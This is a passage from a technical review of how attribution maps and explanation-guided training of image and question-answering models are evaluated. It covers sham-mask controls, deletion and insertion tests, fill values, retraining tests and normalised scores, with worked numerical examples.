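| Ordinary training | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Masked | 0.56 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
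| ActDiff | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Adversarial | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| GradMask | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Ross's penalty | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.08 |

ActDiff raised the AUC from 0.20 to 0.68, but its maps got worse under all three explainers. GradMask had the best map under the explainer used in its training, with IoU rising from 0.10 to 0.17, but its occlusion IoU did not change. Its AUC of 0.49 is no better than guessing but is still well above 0.20, so the network probably relied less on the direction of the beam, and the occlusion score did not reflect this. Across the six rows, the correlation between AUC and occlusion IoU is about 0.2 for hearts and −0.7 for pneumonia, though six points are very few.

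GradMask also improved the maps when there was no shortcut to correct. On a version of the heart data with no link between collection and disease, it raised the input-gradient IoU from 0.48 to 0.55, while AUC rose only from 0.93 to 0.94.

Viviano and colleagues say they now doubt that attribution maps can diagnose a network that has learned the wrong thing. Their results are a good reason not to infer accuracy from IoU, but they test explanation losses less thoroughly than the tables suggest. For Ross's penalty, the search for the best $\lambda$ chose 0.0001, the lowest value allowed, in both medical tasks, so those rows are close to ordinary training and GradMask is the only real test of a loss on maps.

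The pneumonia scores may also be close to chance. If a box covers a fraction $q$ of the image and a map highlights the same fraction at random, the expected overlap is $q^2$ and the IoU is roughly $q/(2-q)$. For a box covering a tenth of the image, the IoU is 0.05, about what several of the networks scored. Differences between such low scores may be mostly noise, which would hide any correlation with accuracy.

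A more basic problem is that the shortcuts are not confined to one part of the image. The direction of the beam changes the appearance of the lungs as well as the shoulders, and Zech and colleagues could identify the hospital from most parts of an X-ray. A network can therefore rely on either shortcut while using only pixels inside the mask. Viviano's team also write that the cause of poor generalisation may not always have a location. It did have one in the synthetic task, where the maps were informative.

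### Plausibility, faithfulness and accuracy

Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022) asked in *VISFIS* whether the link between attribution maps and accuracy depends on how faithful the maps are. Their task was visual question answering, in which a model answers a question about a picture, such as "What colour is the cube?" An object detector first divides the picture into boxes, so each map has one value per box instead of one per pixel.

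These models are known to answer from the wording of the question without using the picture. Ying's team therefore grouped the questions by their opening words and divided each group 80:20 between two sets. They trained on part of one set and used the other as shifted test data, where patterns learned from the wording are less useful. They chose models by accuracy on unshifted data only.

Dembinsky and colleagues took their four objectives from VisFIS: sufficiency, uncertainty, invariance and alignment. The next table shows results on CLEVR-XAI, a collection of computer-generated scenes with exact masks. Plausibility is the rank correlation between the model's map and the human one, times 100. The model's map for that score comes from keep-one-in, an explainer that rates each object by hiding all the others, whereas the full method trains on input gradients.

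| Objective added | Accuracy on shifted data | Plausibility | Sufficiency score | Invariance score | Uncertainty score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.8 | 28.8 | 48.8 | 77.9 | 55.2 |
| Invariance, on masked images | 35.9 | 14.3 | 72.5 | 93.1 | 76.3 |
| Uncertainty | 38.3 | 8.6 | 10.8 | 86.6 | 4.2 |
| Alignment | 41.6 | 37.2 | 61.2 | 79.5 | 64.2 |
| Sufficiency | 40.9 | 16.3 | 76.9 | 90.8 | 81.4 |
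| All four (VisFIS) | 43.8 | 22.7 | 76.7 | 91.7 | 43.6 |

The alignment loss, which trains on maps, improved both plausibility and accuracy. But the full method, which had the highest accuracy, produced less plausible maps than the model trained on labels alone. Across all their models on this dataset, Ying and colleagues found a correlation of 0.14 ± 0.19 between average plausibility and accuracy, a range that includes zero.

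They then sorted about 4 million individual predictions by the faithfulness of the map. They measured faithfulness by keeping or removing the objects that the map ranked highest and recording how far the model's confidence in its answer fell. Among highly faithful maps, the model's answer was right about 90% of the time for the most plausible maps and about 12.5% of the time for the least plausible. Among unfaithful maps, plausibility had almost no relation to accuracy.

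This fits the idea that a map has to be both plausible and faithful before we can learn much from it about what the model relies on. It does not prove that correcting the map corrects the answer, as Ying and colleagues acknowledge. Some questions may just be easier. For example, a question about the only red object in a scene could produce a correct answer, a plausible map and a high faithfulness score because the scene is simple.

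### Scores that repeat the training objectives

The last three columns of the table are what Ying and colleagues call "right for the right reason" metrics. The sufficiency score is accuracy when only the important objects are visible. The invariance score is how often the answer stays the same as unimportant objects appear and disappear. The uncertainty score is the model's average confidence when only unimportant objects are visible.

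Each of these scores closely matches something the team trained for, although none uses an attribution map. The sufficiency objective uses the same masks and fill value as the sufficiency score.

The overlap shows in the results. The uncertainty objective cut the uncertainty score from 55.2 to 4.2, which looks like a dramatic success, but accuracy on shifted data rose by only 1.5 points, and the sufficiency score collapsed from 48.8 to 10.8. The invariance objective on masked images gave the best invariance score in the table and slightly lowered accuracy. (The full method uses a different version of invariance, a penalty on attribution outside the important objects.)

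Ying and colleagues also tested whether the scores help predict which networks will do well on shifted data. They fitted a statistical model to the results of 90 networks, used it to predict the shifted accuracy of 10 others, and repeated this 10,000 times with different splits. Predictions based on ordinary accuracy alone had a correlation of 0.863 with the true values. Adding the three scores lowered this to 0.852, and adding plausibility and faithfulness instead gave 0.861. The networks' average confidence was the only addition that helped, raising the correlation to 0.907.

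On GQA, a set of questions about real photographs, the three scores raised the correlation slightly, from 0.859 to 0.875. With a second model, LXMERT, they lowered it from 0.898 to 0.859. Ying and colleagues still consider the scores reasonable descriptions of how a model ought to behave, but do not recommend them for predicting accuracy on shifted data. The tests covered only shifts in the wording of questions. The invariance score might have been more predictive under a shift in the unimportant objects.

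### Random masks as a placebo

Measuring accuracy avoids the explainer's errors, but a rise in accuracy does not show why the network improved. An explanation loss supplies information about where the evidence is, but it also makes the training data harder to fit, which can improve accuracy by itself.

A sham annotation is a mask with random or deliberately wrong content that goes through the same loss as a real one. It serves the same purpose as a placebo in a medical trial. If sham masks help as much as real ones, the content of the masks is not the cause of the improvement. Friedrich and colleagues ran such a test with arbitrary rectangles, which accounted for most of the gain from one of their methods.

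In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) gave sham annotations to two methods that had improved visual question answering by 8 to 10 points. Both train on input gradients. The original form of HINT trains the model to rank image regions in the same order as people do. Self-critical reasoning (SCR) penalises the model when an unimportant region influences the right answer more than an important one.

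The data, VQA-CPv2, have different answer frequencies in training and testing. If "tennis" is the usual answer to "What sport is this?" in training, it will not be in the test set. Without any annotations, the model got 40.1% of the test questions right. With them, averaged over five runs, it got:

| Annotations | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| From people | 48.2 | 49.1 |
| Inverted, so that irrelevant regions count as important | 48.0 | 49.2 |
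| Random, fixed throughout training | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Random, redrawn in every round | 48.1 | 49.2 |

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the versions with real and sham annotations, even when the sham annotations were the opposite of the truth. On about 90% of questions, the real and sham versions were either both right or both wrong.

Shrestha and colleagues attribute the gain to the extra loss making the model fit the training data less closely (with HINT, training accuracy fell from 84.0% to 73.9%). The model then relies less on which answers usually go with which questions, which helps when those frequencies differ between training and test data. On VQAv2, where the frequencies stay the same, HINT lowered accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%.

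To check this explanation, they replaced the annotations with a penalty that pushes the scores of all answers, right or wrong, towards zero. With the penalty applied to just 1% of the training questions, the model reached 48.9% accuracy on the test set. Because the penalty doesn't use the annotations, it is not plausible that it works by making the model look at the right region.

Models trained on real annotations more often had a relevant region as their most influential one than models trained on sham annotations did. Even so, the most influential region was among the three most relevant for only 29.8% of HINT's correct answers and 19.8% of SCR's. Human annotations therefore produced somewhat better maps than random ones, as measured by the same gradients that the loss used, but no better accuracy.

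One objection is that the "real" annotations may have been poor. *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (2024) argues that many questions in such experiments concern objects missing from the features the model receives, so no training could teach it to use them. Matching annotations to objects by position also labels neighbouring objects as relevant. On GQA, this gave 5.4 relevant objects per question, while matching by meaning gave 2.6. Such errors would make real annotations more similar to sham ones, but they would not explain why sham annotations raise accuracy by 8 points.

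### When real masks do better than random ones

Ying and colleagues ran the same kind of control on VisFIS and got a different result, with the content of the masks clearly affecting accuracy. On shifted CLEVR-XAI data, accuracy was 43.8% with real masks, 33.3% with random masks and 36.8% with none. Real masks also did best on GQA (34.9%, against 29.9% with random masks and 31.8% with none) and on VQA-HAT (31.2%, against 27.5% and 28.8%), whose masks come from people uncovering blurred pictures with a mouse.

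The 10.5-point gap between real and random masks on CLEVR-XAI overstates the benefit of real masks, because the random masks lowered accuracy. A fixed random mask can hide the only object that answers a question, and the sufficiency objective then trains the model to give the right answer anyway, presumably by guessing from the wording. A better comparison is a version of sufficiency that hides a new random set of objects each time, which needs no annotations and reached 39.1% accuracy. By that standard, about 2.3 of the 7.0 points that VisFIS gained were available without annotations, and about 4.7 came from the real masks.

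Ying and colleagues also gave random masks to one objective at a time and real ones to the other three:

| Objective with random masks | Accuracy on shifted data |
|---|---|
| None (all real) | 43.8 |
| Sufficiency | 36.7 |
| Alignment | 39.6 |
| Uncertainty | 41.9 |
| Invariance | 44.2 |

The invariance objective here penalizes attribution to unimportant objects, much like Ross and colleagues' penalty. Replacing its real masks with random ones did no harm, so real masks in this objective apparently contributed nothing when the other three objectives already used them. The alignment loss did require real masks. A sham control that randomized the masks in every objective at once would have missed this difference, and an overall gain in accuracy would have seemed to support both of the losses applied to attribution maps.

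The study also retested the older methods with its own data split. HINT reached 38.0% and SCR 37.3%, both below the 39.1% available without annotations, so the study disagrees with Shrestha's team less than it seems to. However, VisFIS's alignment loss, which has the same aim as HINT's, raised accuracy by 4.8 points on its own. It compares the maps by cosine similarity instead of by rank, and in that test it used expected gradients instead of input gradients, so the details of the loss may matter.

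### CYBORG and the central blob

The most detailed sham controls for images come from Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues (2024), in *Training Better Deep Learning Models Using Human Saliency*. Their method, CYBORG, trains a model so that its class activation maps match human saliency maps. They tested it on detecting synthetic faces, fake irises and abnormal chest X-rays. For faces and irises, people marked the areas that supported their decisions, and for X-rays the maps came from tracking radiologists' eyes.

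Boyd and colleagues averaged the class activation maps over each test set as evidence that the networks use the right areas. CYBORG's averages resembled the human maps and varied little across ten training runs, whereas ordinary networks produced scattered maps that changed from run to run. Because Boyd and colleagues computed these maps with the same method used in training, the result shows that the training target carries over to new images, but it is not independent evidence that the networks rely on those areas.

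Their accuracy controls are more informative. They replaced the human maps with random noise, with inverted human maps, and with a plain blob in the centre of every image. The results are AUCs:

| Task and network | No maps | Noise | Inverted | Central blob | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, DenseNet | 0.528 | 0.559 | 0.460 | 0.754 | 0.714 |
| Faces, ResNet | 0.526 | 0.598 | 0.554 | 0.695 | 0.669 |
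| Faces, Inception | 0.555 | 0.675 | 0.662 | 0.738 | 0.704 |
| Irises, DenseNet | 0.881 | 0.889 | 0.823 | 0.848 | 0.929 |
| X-rays, DenseNet | 0.734 | 0.699 | 0.444 | 0.726 | 0.762 |

On faces, the blob beat the human maps for all three networks. Boyd and colleagues attribute this to how the images were prepared. Every face was cropped and aligned, so a central blob covers the eyes, nose and mouth, which is roughly where people looked on average. The blob therefore usefully directs the network to the middle of the face, so it is not a true placebo. But the result shows that this gain did not require the detail in thousands of individual annotations.

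According to the paper, noise fell far short of the human maps, and inverted maps did worse than no maps. For faces, whether this holds depends on the network. With Inception, noise raised the AUC by 0.120, about 80% of the 0.149 gain from human maps, and inverted maps raised it by 0.107. Part of CYBORG's benefit on faces must therefore come from the extra loss term itself, as with the question-answering models.

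The iris and X-ray results are much stronger evidence that the annotations help. The human maps gave the highest AUC with all three networks, and inverted maps hurt performance every time. Boyd's team point out that the useful features in these images do not have a predictable position, so a fixed blob helps little. Automatic outlines of the iris or chest gave DenseNet an AUC of 0.900 for irises and 0.739 for X-rays. Both scores are higher than with ordinary training and lower than with the human maps, so marking the general area helps a little and the detail in the human maps adds more.

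Human maps raised DenseNet's score on X-rays by only 0.028, but without them the network needed about six times as many training images to reach the same score.

The comparison may slightly favour the human maps. Boyd and colleagues chose the form and weight of the explanation loss by validation AUC for each network and task, and repeated this search for the automatic outlines. The main text doesn't mention a search for the sham maps. The lack of one could explain small differences, but is unlikely to explain an AUC of 0.444 with inverted X-ray maps.

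### Changing the training explainer

Another control keeps the annotations but changes the explainer used in the loss. If accuracy improves only with Grad-CAM, the gain may come from some peculiarity of Grad-CAM. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried this control in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*. Their method combines an explanation loss with adversarial training, which trains a network on images with tiny changes designed to mislead it.

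They trained a ResNet-50 on one collection of photographs and tested it on others with the same five categories. (The caption to these results gives VOC2007 as the training collection, but the numbers match the paper's results for training on Caltech101.) The table shows accuracy on the three other collections:

| Version | LabelMe | SUN09 | VOC2007 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 28.1 | 34.7 | 48.0 | 36.9 |
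| Grad-CAM | 38.2 | 39.0 | 46.6 | 41.3 |
| SmoothGrad | 40.5 | 44.5 | 50.2 | 45.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 35.8 | 42.4 | 50.9 | 43.1 |
| Finer-CAM, a variant of CAM | 38.5 | 44.4 | 45.2 | 42.7 |
| Grad-CAM with human-labelled masks | 40.2 | 45.4 | 56.8 | 47.5 |

Training with each of the four explainers beat ordinary training on average, so the benefit isn't specific to Grad-CAM. Only SmoothGrad improved on Grad-CAM in all three collections, and the table doesn't show how much results varied between runs. The other explainers are also gradient-based or closely related to Grad-CAM, so this is a narrower test than switching to RISE or occlusion would be.

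For the first four explainer rows, Chen and colleagues use a greyscale copy of the image as the reference map to avoid annotating images, assuming that brightness and contrast outline the objects. For a black dog on a white floor, this map rewards attribution to the floor. It is close to a sham annotation, so the gains with it are hard to credit to the model using better evidence. A simpler method in the same study, which penalises large input gradients everywhere without a reference map, averaged 43.0%, more than the Grad-CAM version.

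Accuracy was higher with human-labelled masks, at 47.5%, and adding heavy noise to the greyscale map lowered the average to 38.4%. Accuracy rose with the quality of the reference map, which is some evidence that the map's content matters.

Removing the loss that compares Grad-CAM with the reference map raised accuracy on deliberately misleading images in five of eight collections, lowered it in two and left it unchanged in one. Most of the method's resistance to such images therefore comes from the adversarial training. This test used images from the training collection, so it does not measure how much the loss contributes on new images.

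*Learning To Focus* (2026) likewise extends training based on Grad-CAM to three related explainers, using medical images. It reports classification performance for each explainer but compares their maps only visually.

### What accuracy leaves open

The results so far depend on having test data in which the shortcut fails. In their main experiments, Viviano and colleagues also used such data to choose $\lambda$, by validating on images with the shortcut reversed. They then repeated the pneumonia task with validation images that contained the same shortcut as the training data, and set $\lambda$ to 1. The ordinary network scored 0.92 in validation and 0.37 on the shifted test set. ActDiff, previously the best method, scored 0.83 and 0.33. Its earlier success depended on choosing $\lambda$ with information about the shift that a hospital may not have.

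Unchanged accuracy is also hard to interpret. Knights (2026), in *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost*, fine-tuned a vision transformer to make its attention maps match where people look in photographs. A control model received the same human maps, shuffled so that each was paired with the wrong photograph. The real maps moved the model's attention towards human gaze much more than the shuffled ones, so their content caused the change. Accuracy stayed the same on ordinary photographs, corrupted photographs and ObjectNet, a collection of images of objects in unusual settings.

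Knights presents this as an improvement in interpretability at no cost. But unchanged accuracy cannot show whether the model now uses different, equally predictive evidence or much the same evidence with a more human-looking map. (An equivalent procedure with Grad-CAM on a ResNet-50 failed outright: the maps became less human and accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 80.3% to 68.7%.)

In a more extreme example, Piland and colleagues trained networks with a CYBORG-style loss and a false reference map that marked only the edges of the image. Most of the resulting maps for the correct class pointed to the edges. They report that the networks' performance was unaffected, but give no figures. This is surprising because training with Boyd's inverted X-ray maps pushed AUC below chance. However, the two false maps differ, and it may be easier to train a network to produce activity at the edges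 than to avoid the areas that contain the evidence.

Higher accuracy on shifted data does not necessarily mean that a network relies more on the reference region, because it can also improve just by relying less on the shortcut. In visual question answering, a model that stops favoring "tennis" because it is the usual answer can score higher even if it never uses the racket in the image. A test set that breaks one shortcut also does not test for reliance on others that still work in it.

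Finally, accuracy is measured over a whole test set. A classifier that labels 90% of shifted X-rays correctly might use the lungs in nearly all of them, or it might use the lungs for some patients and an unnoticed cue for the rest. A radiologist looking at one X-ray cannot tell from the 90% whether the classifier used the lungs for that patient.

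## Tests that delete or restore parts of the image

An attribution map is supposed to show which parts of a single image a classifier used. Deletion and insertion tests check this by removing or restoring parts of the image in the order the map ranks them and recording how the classifier's output changes.

### The deletion and insertion scores

Petsiuk and colleagues proposed both scores alongside RISE. The deletion score takes four steps:

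1. Rank the pixels by their value in the map, highest first.
2. Record the model's probability for the class on the full image.
3. Replace the top-ranked pixels with a fill value, a few at a time, and record the probability after each step until no pixels are left.
4. Plot the probability against the fraction deleted and take the area under the curve.

If the recorded probabilities are $p_0, p_1, \dots, p_n$, the area is

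$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p_{i-1}+p_i}{2}.$$

A low deletion score is good because it means the probability fell early. The insertion test starts from a heavily blurred copy and restores the pixels in the same order, so a high score is good. It starts from a blur because sharp-edged pieces on a plain background can look like an object that isn't there. The deletion test replaces pixels with a constant value because a good classifier can often work out what a small blurred patch contained.

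For example, suppose an X-ray has four regions: a metal token, the upper lungs, the lower lungs and an empty corner. For simplicity, assume that in both tests the probability of pneumonia is the sum of the visible regions' contributions, which are 0.6 for the token, 0.2 for the upper lungs, 0.1 for the lower lungs and 0 for the corner. One map ranks the regions in that order. A second map ranks the upper lungs first, then the lower lungs, the token and the corner.

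| Regions deleted or restored | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, token first | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Deletion, lungs first | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.44 |
| Insertion, token first | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.69 |
| Insertion, lungs first | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.46 |

In the first row, the averages of neighbouring values are 0.6, 0.2, 0.05 and 0, and their mean is 0.21. The token-first map scores better on both tests, although a radiologist would prefer the other map, which scores better on the pointing game and the mass share. Petsiuk's team give a similar example of a classifier that recognises a car partly by the road. A score based on a box around the car penalises a map for highlighting the road, even if the classifier uses it.

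Deletion and insertion therefore need no human mask, and they measure faithfulness rather than the plausibility measured by the localisation scores. For the same reason, a good score doesn't show that the model uses the right evidence. In the example, the map that scores best is one that reveals the classifier's reliance on the token.

For each map in the table, the two areas add up to 0.9, because the regions missing from one test are present in the other. When the regions' contributions are additive and both tests use the same fill, insertion gives no information beyond deletion. The tests can give conflicting results when regions are redundant or jointly necessary, or when the fills differ.

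### Whether the tests favour RISE

RISE ranks parts of the image by hiding them and recording the network's output, and the deletion test then hides them again. If the network responds oddly to patches of the fill value, that response affects both the RISE map and the deletion curve, and the map scores well for predicting it, though it may be a poor guide to how the network treats unaltered images. Ju and colleagues found this kind of bias in text, where each explainer did best in the test that removed words the same way it did.

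RISE came first in the paper that introduced the scores. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, its deletion score was 0.108, compared with 0.122 for LIME, 0.123 for Grad-CAM and 0.142 for occlusion. Its insertion score was also the best, at 0.727, with the others between 0.662 and 0.694. Occlusion also hides parts of the image but came last on both scores, so using masks does not guarantee the best score.

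*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* provides a larger comparison. Its networks classify semiconductor wafers by their pattern of defects, using 64 × 64 maps of which chips failed. The study paired each of four network designs with an explainer suited to it. Three got Grad-CAM. The fourth, a vision transformer called ViT-Tiny, got attention rollout, which multiplies the attention weights through all the layers to estimate how much each patch feeds into the decision. The study then applied RISE to all four as a control. The table shows deletion scores (lower is better) for one trained network of each design on 198 wafers:

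| Network | Own explainer | RISE | Own explainer, blurred fill |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 with attention modules | 0.486 | 0.091 | 0.559 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.544 | 0.130 | 0.681 |
| Swin-Tiny | 0.432 | 0.096 | 0.700 |
| ViT-Tiny | 0.221 | 0.093 | 0.693 |

The networks' scores differ widely when each is paired with its own explainer, and ViT-Tiny appears far easier to explain than the rest. With RISE, the scores are nearly equal, so the gap in the first column comes mostly from the explainers rather than the networks. Grad-CAM did about as well as a random order of pixels for the ResNet (0.486 against 0.498) and slightly worse for the DenseNet (0.544 against 0.508). For the ResNet, it highlighted almost the same area in the upper left of every wafer, whatever the defect.

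This is a good use of a held-out explainer, but RISE may lead partly because it and the deletion test both set pixels to zero. Zero is at least a natural choice here, because it is the value of the background around the wafer.

The same study found the opposite on MVTec AD, a set of photographs of manufactured products, where the networks had to tell good items from defective ones. On 200 defective items, RISE's deletion scores ranged from 0.656 to 0.938 (lower is better). RISE scored worse than Grad-CAM on all three networks where Grad-CAM was used, with the largest gap on the ResNet (0.886 against 0.413). It scored better only on ViT-Tiny, where it was compared with attention rollout (0.656 against 0.770). RISE therefore does not automatically do well on the deletion test.

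The study suggests that the networks' different pretraining may explain the wide spread. Alternatively, blacked-out patches may make an item look defective. Most of RISE's masked images would then get a high probability of "defective" whatever they showed, and the map would be mostly noise. Insertion scores were high for every network and explainer (0.79 to 0.94), which fits this explanation. Finer masks did not help consistently, but the study doesn't appear to have increased the number of masks to match, and Sakowicz found that fine grids need many more masks.

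ViT-Tiny's attention maps overlapped most with the true defects on MVTec (an IoU of 0.244, compared with 0.102 to 0.141 for the Grad-CAM maps), but they had the worst deletion score of the architecture-specific explainers.

### The fill value decides part of the result

The last column of the wafer table shows results for the deletion test with a blur instead of zeros. ViT-Tiny drops from first to third, almost level with Swin-Tiny in last, and the ResNet comes first. According to the study, blurring a small cluster of failed chips leaves some of it visible, which penalises a map for picking out the cluster precisely. The blur test did not include RISE, so it is unclear whether RISE would have kept its lead.

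The fill matters even for a model whose workings are completely known. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) proves this for linear models, where the output is a weighted sum of the pixels. Suppose one pixel has value 0.9 and weight 1, and another has value 0.1 and weight 3. Setting the first to zero changes the output by 0.9 and setting the second to zero changes it by 0.3, so the first pixel matters more. But if the test adds random noise with an average of 0.5, the expected changes are 0.5 and 1.5, so the second matters more. RISE, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient times input are optimal with the zero fill, while plain gradients and SmoothGrad are optimal with noise. All of them describe the model correctly, but the first four measure the effect of setting a pixel to zero, and the last two measure how sensitive the output is to changes in the pixel.

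Picard's team also tested more than 15 explainers on a ResNet-50 with 11 fills, including noise, single colours, local averages and shuffled pixels. The deletion ranking changed greatly with the fill. The insertion ranking was much more stable, but Picard and colleagues think this is because the insertion score depends mostly on unfamiliar images. They measured unfamiliarity as an altered image's distance from the nearest training image in the network's internal representation. About 80% of the insertion score came from images far from any training image, whereas most of the deletion score came from more familiar ones. The insertion test may therefore mainly reward maps that quickly turn an unfamiliar image into a recognisable one.

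A good fill would remove information while keeping the image similar to the training images, but none of the fills tested did both. With most fills, the network confidently predicted a class even when the fill covered the whole image. Generating a realistic replacement doesn't solve the problem. If a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them, an image generator filling in the missing background will add more snow, restoring the evidence that the deletion was meant to remove.

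Picard and colleagues propose optimising a fill image for each network so that the activity feeding the network's last layer is close to zero. This fill removes information with less distortion than the standard fills and is useful for comparing explainers on one network. However, a network would get different fills before and after explanation-guided training, so the test would differ between the two versions.

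### Coarse maps and the end of the curve

Many attribution maps have a few high values and a large area near zero. Xu, Plumbley and Wang (2026), in *Explainable AI in Speaker Recognition*, object that the standard tests continue until they have deleted or restored everything. The order of the near-zero pixels is almost arbitrary, so the later part of the curve is close to a test of random masking. The paper also cites earlier speaker recognition results in which the insertion curves for three methods related to Grad-CAM nearly overlapped and could not separate the methods.

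The arbitrary order doesn't affect the deletion area if the probability has already fallen to zero, because the remaining steps add nothing. On ImageNet, Picard's team found that most of the deletion score comes from a fairly small number of steps. The objection is stronger for a network that still gives the right answer after everything the map highlights has been deleted.

Xu and colleagues' replacement drops insertion and deletes only pixels whose map value is at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. It adds up the falls in accuracy and gives more weight to early ones:

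$$\text{score} = \sum_j \frac{P_j - P_{j+1}}{R_j},$$

where $P_j$ is the accuracy at step $j$ and $R_j$ is the average fraction of the input deleted by then. A high score is good. They tried it on a ResNet-34 that recognises speakers from spectrograms, which are images of how a sound's frequencies change over time. They compared Grad-CAM with LayerCAM, which gives every position in a feature map its own weight:

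| Source of the map | Grad-CAM | LayerCAM |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | 10.14 | 15.50 |
| Second layer | 9.40 | 12.58 |
| Third layer | 8.90 | 10.27 |
| Last layer | 10.12 | 9.52 |

LayerCAM on the first layer is clearly the best by this score, but a separate demonstration suggests otherwise. Xu's team joined recordings of two speakers, one in the left half of the spectrogram and one in the right. Last-layer Grad-CAM put 76.3% of its mass on the left half when they asked for the first speaker and 19.6% when they asked for the second. First-layer LayerCAM put 51.7% and 46.1% there, so it hardly distinguished the speakers.

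Xu and colleagues attribute this to first-layer maps following the fine lines of the voice, while last-layer maps are broad and also cover silence. Deleting the same number of pixels therefore removes more sound with a first-layer map, regardless of who is speaking. They acknowledge that this biases their score towards shallow layers.

The size of the deleted regions can matter in the same way. A network may still recognise a shape after scattered pixels are deleted, but not after the same number are deleted in one block. Since Grad-CAM maps are coarse and input gradients are speckled, comparing them also means comparing two ways of damaging an image. Deleting whole regions of similar size, ranked by their average attribution, reduces this difference but also discards any correct fine detail in the maps.

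### Retraining after deletion

Masked images may be unfamiliar to a network trained on intact ones. Remove and retrain (ROAR), a test by Hooker and colleagues, addresses this by deleting the top-ranked pixels from every training and test image and training a new network on the altered training images. If accuracy falls sharply, the deleted pixels must have carried information about the label. Surprisingly, many popular explainers did no better than random deletion.

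*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2025) traces this largely to negative attributions, which mark evidence against the chosen class. Deleting the pixels with the highest values first leaves the negative ones in the image. In a handwritten 7, the negative pixels can form a 1, and in a 9 they can form a 4. A new network can learn to classify these leftover shapes as 7 and 9.

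Cai's team therefore keep the highest-ranked pixels and delete the rest. The table shows percentage accuracy after retraining, with 90% of the pixels deleted in both versions of the test. If an explainer is good, accuracy should be low when the highest-ranked pixels are deleted and high when only those pixels remain.

| Explainer | Digits, top 90% deleted | Digits, top 10% kept | STL-10 photographs, top 90% deleted | STL-10 photographs, top 10% kept |
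|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 78.6 | 78.6 | 60.2 | 60.2 |
| Input gradients | 88.9 | 94.4 | 62.2 | 60.4 |
| SmoothGrad | 89.3 | 97.3 | 65.9 | 62.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 97.0 | 99.0 | 60.7 | 72.0 |

Integrated gradients looks like the worst explainer for digits in the first version of the test and the best in the second. Cai and colleagues prefer the second partly because it ranks integrated gradients above SmoothGrad and SmoothGrad above plain gradients, as they expect from theory. This is weak support, because such a test is meant to check whether the theory holds for real networks. When integrated gradients did no better than random on Swin-T, a transformer trained on ImageNet, the researchers blamed the explainer and not the test.

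Retraining has a more serious drawback for anyone studying shortcuts, because it tests what a new network can learn and not what the original one relied on. Suppose the original classifier uses only the metal token, and a faithful map highlights it. After the token is deleted, a new network can learn from the lungs and still be accurate, so the faithful map scores poorly. Keeping only the highlighted pixels has a similar problem. A network can learn from either the tokens or the lungs alone, so an unfaithful map of the lungs could score as well as the faithful one. The pattern of kept pixels can also reveal the label, so a map that drew a different symbol for each class would score well regardless of what the image showed underneath.

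A version by Cai and colleagues partly avoids this by retraining only the original network's last layer. It uses a tenth of the data and fewer rounds, and they estimate that it is 100 times faster than full retraining. If the network's internal features contain nothing useful about the lungs, the new last layer cannot use the lungs. But networks often compute features that don't affect their output, so an explanation can still score well for highlighting evidence that the original decision did not depend on.

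### Comparing two differently trained models

The problems described so far affect comparisons between explainers on one model. Explanation-guided training produces a second model, and its deletion score can differ from the original model's because the attribution map changed or because the new model responds differently to images with parts deleted.

Suppose guided training corrects the X-ray classifier completely, so that it no longer depends on the token and either lung region alone is enough for a probability of 0.9. A perfect map ranks the two lung regions first. During deletion, the probabilities are 0.9, 0.9, 0, 0 and 0, which gives an area of 0.34. During insertion, they are 0, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9, which gives an area of 0.79.

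| Classifier, each with a perfect map | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Relies mostly on the token | 0.21 | 0.69 |
| Relies only on the lungs | 0.34 | 0.79 |

The insertion score improves, but the deletion score gets worse because the new evidence is redundant. This happens even though both maps are perfect and the second classifier is clearly better. Redundant evidence can affect Dembinsky's faithfulness score in the same way.

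Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, analyse the same problem for text. Their main score is the average fall in the model's output as a test deletes words from highest to lowest attribution, so higher is better. In one example, two linear models each have four features and an output of 1. The first has weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the second has weights of 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. With exactly correct attributions, the first scores 0.75 and the second 0.90, because the second relies on fewer features.

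The range of possible scores also differed between real language models. On short restaurant reviews, the best achievable score was around 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be close to perfect for the first and poor for the second. Edin and colleagues found eleven published studies that compare such scores across models without correcting for the difference in range. They recommend making this correction even when two models differ only in their random seed.

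Their correction finds the lowest and highest scores that any order of deletion can achieve for a given model and input, and places the map's score between them:

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{lowest}}{\text{highest} - \text{lowest}}.$$

Trying every order is possible only for very short texts, so the search for longer texts keeps only the few best partial orders at each step. The correction often changed which model scored as more faithful but had little effect on the ranking of explainers within a model. On longer Yelp reviews, for instance, when the test deleted the least important words first, the rank correlation between corrected and uncorrected scores was 0.47 for models and 0.97 for explainers.

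The tests covered only text, but the method would also work for an image divided into regions. With 49 regions and the five best orders kept at each step, the paper's formula gives about 12,000 runs of the model, a little more than a RISE map needs. The correction doesn't make masked images more familiar to the network, though, and the highest achievable score may come from an order that triggers odd responses to the fill.

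### Consistent maps for brain tumours

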